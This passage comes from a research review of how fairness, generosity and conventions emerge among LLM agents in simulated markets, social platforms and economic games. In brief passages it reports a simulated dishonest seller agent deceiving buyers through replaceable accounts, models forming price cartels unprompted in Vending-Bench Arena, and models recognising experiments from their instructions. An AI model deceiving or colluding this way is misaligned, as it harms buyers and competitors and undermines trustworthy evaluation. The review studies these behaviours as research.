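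In a second market, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers, and one dishonest agent controls several of the seller accounts and advertises poor cars as good ones. When buyers' ratings of an account fall below 30% positive, the agent replaces it with a new one that starts at 80%. With three dishonest accounts, fraudulent sales made up less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, that share rose to between 10% and 17%, and buyers made about 40% fewer purchases. The ease of opening new accounts therefore hurts honest sellers as well as buyers.

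Prompting buyers to check prices and reputations cut the fraudulent share by about 30% in one setting. A trained buyer avoided fraud more reliably but still accepted only 17% to 33% of honest offers, so protecting buyers from deception can also exclude honest sellers.

### Why one market overcharges and another collapses

The double auction and the price war both give sellers a profit goal, but other features of their designs pull prices in opposite directions:

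| Feature | Double auction | Price war |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between sellers | One per seller each round, unless disabled | None |
| Prices sellers can see | Recent bids and asks from everyone | A sample of rivals' previous prices |
| Most a seller can sell | One lot per round | Its whole stock |
| Buyers | LLM agents that bargain | Programs that choose the cheapest firm they see |
| Cost of selling nothing | A missed profit | Overhead, and eventually bankruptcy |

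The limit on how much each seller can sell may matter as much as the messages. An auction seller can sell only one lot per round, and there are enough buyers for every seller, so it gains little by undercutting the others. In the price war, a firm that charges one cent less than its rivals can take every customer who compares prices. Neither study varied this limit, so its effect is untested.

More information can raise or lower prices. Sellers that see one another's prices can notice when a rival breaks a pricing agreement, but customers that see more prices tend to buy from the seller that breaks it. Different models can also fail in different ways. Karten and colleagues cite Vending-Bench Arena, a competition between simulated vending businesses, in which leading models formed price cartels on their own.

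### Agents that buy and sell for people

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market in which LLM assistants shop for invented customers and other LLM agents represent invented businesses. The assistants accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market, and almost never accepted the third. A worse offer can therefore win by arriving sooner. Even when businesses offer the same service at the same price, so that the customer loses nothing, slower sellers are excluded.

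False claims also diverted sales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every form of manipulation that Bansal and colleagues tried, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid more to dishonest businesses. The agents didn't learn from earlier transactions, so the experiment can't show whether honest dealing or fair treatment of late offers would spread.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent one week in December 2025 buying and selling real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. After an interview with each participant, the agents negotiated without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the items.

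Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market but didn't carry out their deals. In two of them, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. An item brought in $2.68 more on average when Opus sold it and cost $2.45 less when Opus bought it, while the median price was only $12. Participants hardly noticed the difference and rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

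The scale ran from deals unfair to one party to deals unfair to the other, so it may have hidden some of the unfairness. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, bad deals for Haiku's buyers would cancel out bad deals for its sellers. Even so, when 28 participants who had used both models ranked the results, 11 preferred the run in which Haiku had represented them. People may therefore accept an unequal division without a norm that it is fair, because they can't see what a stronger agent would have achieved.

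Some tools for fair dealing already exist outside such trials. ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives agents a public record of identity and reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined its records up to 13 May and found far more registrations than deployed agents. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), current protocols cover access, payment and identity, but none determines which agent gets a resource when many compete for it.

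### Social platforms for agents

Records from two social platforms are larger and cover more time, but they contain posts and replies instead of trades. On Chirper.ai, people write a description of an agent, and the platform runs the agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents over about a year. Agents tended to follow others whose posts already resembled theirs. Connected agents then grew more alike, including those that had started without a description.

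This is consistent with social influence, but Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive, not causal. They also found that the agents' posts became easier to recognise as AI-written over time. If all agents drifted towards a similar style, connected agents could grow more alike without copying one another.

The agents showed little sign of excluding those that behaved badly. Agents with at least one toxic post received slightly more attention than the rest, and toxic and non-toxic agents separated from each other less than toxic and non-toxic users do on human platforms.

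Research on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has made stronger claims about norms. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for recurring kinds of post in 189 of the forum's larger communities, and reported a clear norm in 68.8% of them. But 57% of all posts on the platform were fixed-format messages for creating a digital token, and the paper counted groups of these messages as norms. Agents can write similar posts because they use the same template, even if none of them expects others to follow it.

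The complaints about these messages are better evidence. Of 886 posts that discussed them in unrelated communities, 34% objected, and some called them spam. Similarly, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that risky instructions attracted more replies that tried to enforce norms. These replies show disapproval, but a norm also has to change what agents do.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found little sign of such an effect. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. Agents returned one another's interactions 3.3% of the time, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Their behaviour changed when Moltbook changed the checklist that agents fetch and carry out at regular intervals. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in that checklist. A sudden increase in approval could therefore result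 from the platform's instructions, even if it looked like spreading generosity.

Owners influence their agents as well. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which they set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the regularity of each agent's posting to estimate how much of the activity was directed by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, while 54.8% had the irregular timing that Li associates with human prompting. Timing is an indirect measure, since an agent can post irregularly for other reasons. Four accounts also wrote 32% of all the comments, so a few operators can make a behaviour look widespread.

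### What the field evidence leaves out

None of these field observations tracks a fairness or generosity norm over time. *Project Deal* lasted a week and asked people about fairness only afterwards. The platform studies cover two weeks to a year, but agents that post or upvote don't give up anything comparable to a contribution in a public-goods game. The reciprocity figures in these studies count returned comments or follows rather than favours.

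Some agents now trade with real money, which could provide better evidence. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. To detect a spreading norm, researchers would need to follow the same agents for months, compare the agents' offers to new partners before and after dealing with fairer traders, and record every change owners or platforms made to the agents' instructions.

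## Comparisons with people and tests of robustness

Because there is so little field evidence, most conclusions about norms among LLM agents rest on simulated games. Several researchers have therefore tested these games by comparing agents with people, changing the payoffs, rewording the prompts and enlarging the populations.

Whether agents need to behave like people depends on the purpose of a study. An economist might use agents in place of people, for example to predict how residents would respond to a new tax. If the agents were more generous than people, the prediction would be wrong. A company that wants to know how purchasing agents will treat one another doesn't need them to resemble people. Both the economist and the company need results that hold when the prompt's format changes, such as when the prompt is rewritten as a bulleted list.

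### From the first round to the last

In August 2026, Bin Tareaf compared twelve open-weight models with published results from experiments with people. The models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and only one, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, was trained to reason. Before the first run, Bin Tareaf set how close an average had to be to the human result to count as a match, for example within 10 percentage points for contributions and 5 for ultimatum offers.

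| Outcome | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public-goods contribution, first round | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public-goods contribution, last round | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Gift in the dictator game | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Agreement on a name | Always | 10 of 12 |

Even the match in the first round may be partly a coincidence. Two of the eight matching models gave an average of exactly half their tokens in every run, which looks like a default equal split. People can reach the same average because some give everything and others give nothing. In the comparison with human networks, behaviour also differed despite similar averages.

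Contributions in human groups usually fall as the game goes on. Of the eleven language models, seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same and only one contributed less. Contributions from a simple program with a fixed rule for conditional cooperation fell from 48% to 7%, so it followed the human pattern better than ten of the eleven models.

The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions. But eight of the eleven models already contributed at least 78% in the last round without punishment. There was therefore much less free-riding to correct than in human groups, which makes the model and human results hard to compare.

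Larger models didn't consistently behave more like people. In one game, players request between 11 and 20 points and earn a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other player. As models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, their choices in this game became more like people's, but their last-round contributions to the public good fell from 100% to zero.

These comparisons are limited because the human data come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and ultimatum offers vary across cultures. The models are also much weaker than the best current ones, so the results don't show how those would compare with people.

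### Following the payoffs or repeating a familiar game

Language models' training data includes descriptions of many of these games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents in the naming game of Ashery and colleagues may simply have reproduced material from that data. They gave the game's prompt to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the game would converge.

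In *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”*, the original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), answered that the models had described a game between two players. If agents kept their first successful name, as the models recommended, different pairs would keep different names and the population would not agree. Prior knowledge of the game also cannot easily explain why some populations abandon an established name without any committed agents.

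This reply is strong for the naming game, because the research literature gives no reason to expect M to beat Q. It is weaker for games with famous results. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage may prevent useful tests of the ultimatum game. In their informal trials in early 2024, most models' outputs cited the literature as the basis for their choices.

One remedy is to invent a game that is not in any model's training data, but Barrie and Törnberg point out that this is difficult because the game must also capture some human behaviour worth studying. Bin Tareaf used a simpler method, keeping the familiar game but changing its payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer advantageous.

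In the changed ultimatum game, a responder that refuses gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder that maximizes its points should refuse an offer of 37, but one that repeats the usual human pattern, refusing only offers below about a third of the total, would accept it. Offers of 10 or 50 can't distinguish the two, because both responders would refuse 10 and accept 50.

The useful offers therefore lie between 30 and 40, and most models never made one when they played as proposers. Bin Tareaf solved this by giving every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50, many times over. The table shows how the highest offer that each model tended to refuse, its cut-off, changed when refusing began to pay 40:

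| Change in the cut-off | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill 7B |
| Moved in the right direction | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Moved in the wrong direction | Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral 7B |
| Did not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| No clear cut-off | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a memorised boundary. It refused an offer of 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing those would have earned it more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

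An average refusal rate would hide these differences. A model that refused every offer would make the higher-paying choice on six of the eight offers where the choice matters (at 40, both choices pay the same), so it would seem to follow the payoffs even though its choices didn't depend on them. Only the model trained in reasoning fully adjusted. This fits the evidence from gossip games that reasoning makes agents more responsive to incentives, but the result comes from a single small model.

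The prisoner's dilemma gave a similar result. Bin Tareaf changed the game's payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds of every run, then defected in the last round of 32% of them. Last-round defection makes sense in the ordinary game, but here it only loses points, so the model seems to have repeated a pattern from its training. Three of ten models showed such an effect.

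Asking models what they recognise, as Barrie and Törnberg did, is a poor test of leakage, because whether a model could name a game didn't predict how it played. Changing the payoffs is a better test because it measures behaviour. For someone studying the agents themselves, knowledge from training isn't contamination, since agents carry it into real use. But a supplier negotiation may not look enough like a textbook game to bring out the same behaviour.

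### Agreement before the agents have met

Bin Tareaf counts a naming convention as established when 95% of the last 50 pairings match, so the minimum is 50 pairings. Six models took exactly that many. In the five with full records, all of the first twenty pairings matched on the first name in the list, so the agents could hardly have learned it from one another.

All the agents had seen the names in the same order, which may have contributed to what first looked like pure recall. When each agent received its own shuffled list, the five models took 75 to 129 pairings to agree. They still settled on the same names as before, so they shared a preference for particular labels, but they now had to resolve some disagreements. A classic simulation of agents with no preferences took a median of 2,076 pairings. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list from the start in their naming game, so this problem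 doesn't affect their results.

Bin Tareaf rated only one result, convention formation, as robust to changes in the set-up, partly because it did not reverse in a version that rewards agents for choosing different names. This is odd evidence of robustness, because agents that followed their payoffs would have stopped matching.

The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. Of the nine models with a convention to test, two needed a minority of 20%, two needed 30% and three needed 40%. In the other two, even 40% was not enough. None of these thresholds fell within the human range of 21–25%. They varied less than in the earlier experiments, where they ran from 2% to 67%, perhaps because those experiments included weak conventions. Here, each population had presumably settled on a name its model already favoured, which would make all of these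 conventions strong.

### The same instructions in another layout

Bin Tareaf tested prompt changes that should not affect an agent's behavior, such as listing the two possible actions in the opposite order, and found a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the substance of the prompt, such as telling agents to be selfish, had an effect in 56 of 111. The few significant effects from the first kind of change were large. Reversing the order of the actions, for example, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

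Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found even larger effects in newer models. In their prisoner's dilemma, two agents running on the same model play ten rounds. Each prompt describes the agent as a strategic player that wants to maximise its long-term payoff. When the researchers changed this description from a paragraph to a bulleted list, cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, a drop of 75.2 points. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of each part of the prompt:

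| Part of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the agent's description | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Wording of the game's rules | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Format of the history | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Two of Gemini's differences (9 and 14) could be due to chance, and so could the effects of the history's format on Claude and DeepSeek.

The two descriptions of the agent differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The paragraph ends by telling the agent to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate item, "Stay strategic and competitive". The list may have made competition more prominent, so layout alone might not account for all 75 points. Even so, an experimenter could easily have written either version without expecting the choice to matter.

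Such effects can be larger when LLM agents play each other. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs, including one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. Changing from a paragraph to a list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The effect was also larger between two agents of the same model for Claude, by 46 points, and for Gemini, by 29, but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek.

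Interaction between agents can amplify the effect of a small prompt change. Suppose an agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If a new prompt raises its chance of defecting unprovoked from 1% to 10% per round, its cooperation rate with a partner that always cooperates falls from 99% to 90%. When two such agents play each other for ten rounds, the same prompt change lowers their average cooperation rate from 91% to 45%, because one unprovoked defection ends cooperation on both sides. Interaction can also shrink the effect if both agents soon settle on the same behaviour under either prompt.

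The comparison probably overstates how much interaction adds. One of the four programs always defects, and an agent has good reason to defect against it under any prompt, so including it lowers the average effect against programs. Comparing with only the program that copies its opponent would be fairer, since that program also responds to defection.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, written by the same four researchers earlier, in May, argues that stronger claims need more testing. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should at least test other prompts, random seeds and models. One that explains why a norm spreads should also vary the agents' memory and the rules of interaction, and one that recommends a policy should meet the highest standard. Chen's allocation experiments, which used four wordings and many models, come closer to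 these standards than most studies of giving.

### From small groups to large ones

Since live agents are expensive, researchers would like to infer from eight agents what thousands would do. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose a way to estimate this before running the large simulation. They split the effect of a mechanism such as gossip in a population of *N* agents into

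*E*(*N*) = Σⱼ *q*ⱼ(*N*) × Δⱼ(*N*),

plus any interactions between its parts. Here *q*ⱼ is the share of decisions that information of type *j* reaches, and Δⱼ is how much it changes a decision that it does reach. Researchers can often work out *q*ⱼ from the simulation's code and measure Δⱼ by asking a model for single decisions.

In a simulation with simple rule-based agents, each victim of bad behaviour told four others chosen at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions informed by relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and gossip had almost no effect. A public record kept the share near 93%. The agents responded to information in the same way throughout, but in large populations private gossip rarely reached them.

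Wu and Xiao predicted that gossip fails at a population size proportional to the number of agents each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts. In their first test, the failure point rose much more slowly than predicted. Agents in that test could remember only twenty reports, so new reports may have pushed out old ones. The prediction held once they removed the memory limit and changed how they measured failure. LLM agents also have limited room in their prompts, so the first test may be the more realistic one.

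To measure how language models respond to reports, the researchers had them decide whether to give to a partner in a donation game. When a report said that the partner had previously kept a donation, their main model stopped giving to that partner. The same report about somebody else had no detectable effect. When the report gave only a count, such as five complaints, the models responded to the number of complaints, and population size had no apparent additional effect. When the report also gave the percentage, the two models tested with this wording became more lenient as the population grew. A growing platform might therefore keep a norm of giving if it displays "5 complaints" but lose it if it displays "0.5% complained".

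In a full simulation with one programmed defector, gossip led agents to refuse to give ten times in a group of eight but never in a group of 64, despite 945 opportunities. But one defector is a smaller share of the larger group, so fewer decisions there concerned it. A fair test would keep the share of defectors constant.

This analysis suggests that Zhu and colleagues' gossip game could work in larger groups, because every message goes to everyone. Beyond some size, though, the messages would no longer fit in a prompt. The method can't locate such limits precisely. In one test on a published model, Wu and Xiao's estimate of the point of collapse was too low by a factor of two or more.

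They also found that one model's rate of giving when it had no information rose from about 60% to 93% within days, under the same model name. Differences between conditions were more stable than the rates themselves. It is therefore risky to compare the generosity of two models from separate studies, even when the games are identical.

### Six principles that most studies break

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six requirements for simulations that claim to show how people behave in groups. Its September 2026 version applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers and reports that 91.1% break at least one, close to the 35 of 39 in an earlier pilot. Only 14 studies satisfied all six. The table gives the share of studies that met each principle, leaving out those that reported too little to judge:

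| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Public goods and shared resources | Ultimatum, dictator and similar games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85% | 80% | 81% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to real agents, not invented statistics | 93% | 96% | 69% |
| Memory | Agents retain something between rounds | 84% | 96% | 53% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents to the expected result | 47% | 58% | 57% |
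| Unawareness | Agents can't recognise the experiment | 38% | 11% | 0% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with human data | 36% | 30% | 56% |

Language models made two of these judgements. For unawareness, six models tried to guess each experiment from its instructions, and a study failed if at least three guessed correctly. This is a reasonable test of whether models recognise an experiment, though recognising it may not change their behaviour. For minimal control, the same models checked the prompts for steering. Depending on the model, 28% to 73% of studies passed, and the models often objected to personality descriptions that human reviewers accepted, so the 47% is a rough estimate.

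The researchers also corrected the faults in five experiments and repeated them. They report that group effects often vanished or reversed, but in most of their results the effects only became smaller. In a simulation of fake news, for example, deleting an instruction to show confirmation bias reduced the share of believers from 56% to 33%. In another experiment, agents were less likely to follow a majority when they had to infer its opinion from a discussion than when the prompt stated how many others had chosen each answer. The result on how social networks grow still held. None of the five experiments involved sharing or giving.

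*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that ask how a collective of machines behaves. This exemption covers much of the research on norms among LLM agents, so some of the failures don't matter there. For example, a population of identical agents is a good model of a company that runs a thousand copies of one assistant, even though it would be a poor model of a town. These studies also don't need human data. Steering is still a problem, because if a prompt tells agents to be fair, the study can't show that fairness arose from their interactions.

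### Who supplies the stakes

Even in studies with neutral prompts, researchers usually tell agents what they can gain or lose. Anagnou and Salge's objection to goals in prompts (November 2026) also applies to these payoffs. Formal models already predict that the points in the naming game will produce a convention, so researchers who observe one learn little about what agents would do without a score. Researchers also set payoffs in experiments with people, but they know much more about what people care about outside the laboratory.

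The argument is stronger for conventions than for generosity. In a public-goods game without sanctions or reputation, the payoffs favour giving nothing, yet many models contribute. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% across models facing the same payoffs, so the differences must come from the models or how each one interprets the prompt.

Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated stakes" for the concerns a model acts on because of its training. They cite an experiment in which models voted in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer. Models sided with their colleagues more often when votes were public or would count in a performance review. If an agent acts as if it wants approval, other agents can enforce a norm on it without changing its payoffs. This could be why public reprimands were so effective in Chen's experiments.

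Anagnou and Salge call a behaviour a norm only if similar groups could have settled on a different one. High-speed trading fails this test because competition drives every firm towards the highest possible speed. A naming convention also fails in populations so large that they always settle on the same word. The definition seems too strict for fairness, because most people would still call equal division a norm even if every group of agents came to punish unequal offers.

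Anagnou and Salge propose running the same interaction with explicit payoffs and again with an open instruction that leaves the agents to judge what matters, to find out what they prioritize when they aren't given a score. Researchers could also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, or replay the logs of a working system with the links between agents cut. If purchasing agents told only to get a good deal settled on equal terms, then abandoned them once they could no longer refuse or reward one another, that would be good evidence that the agents themselves had been maintaining the norm.
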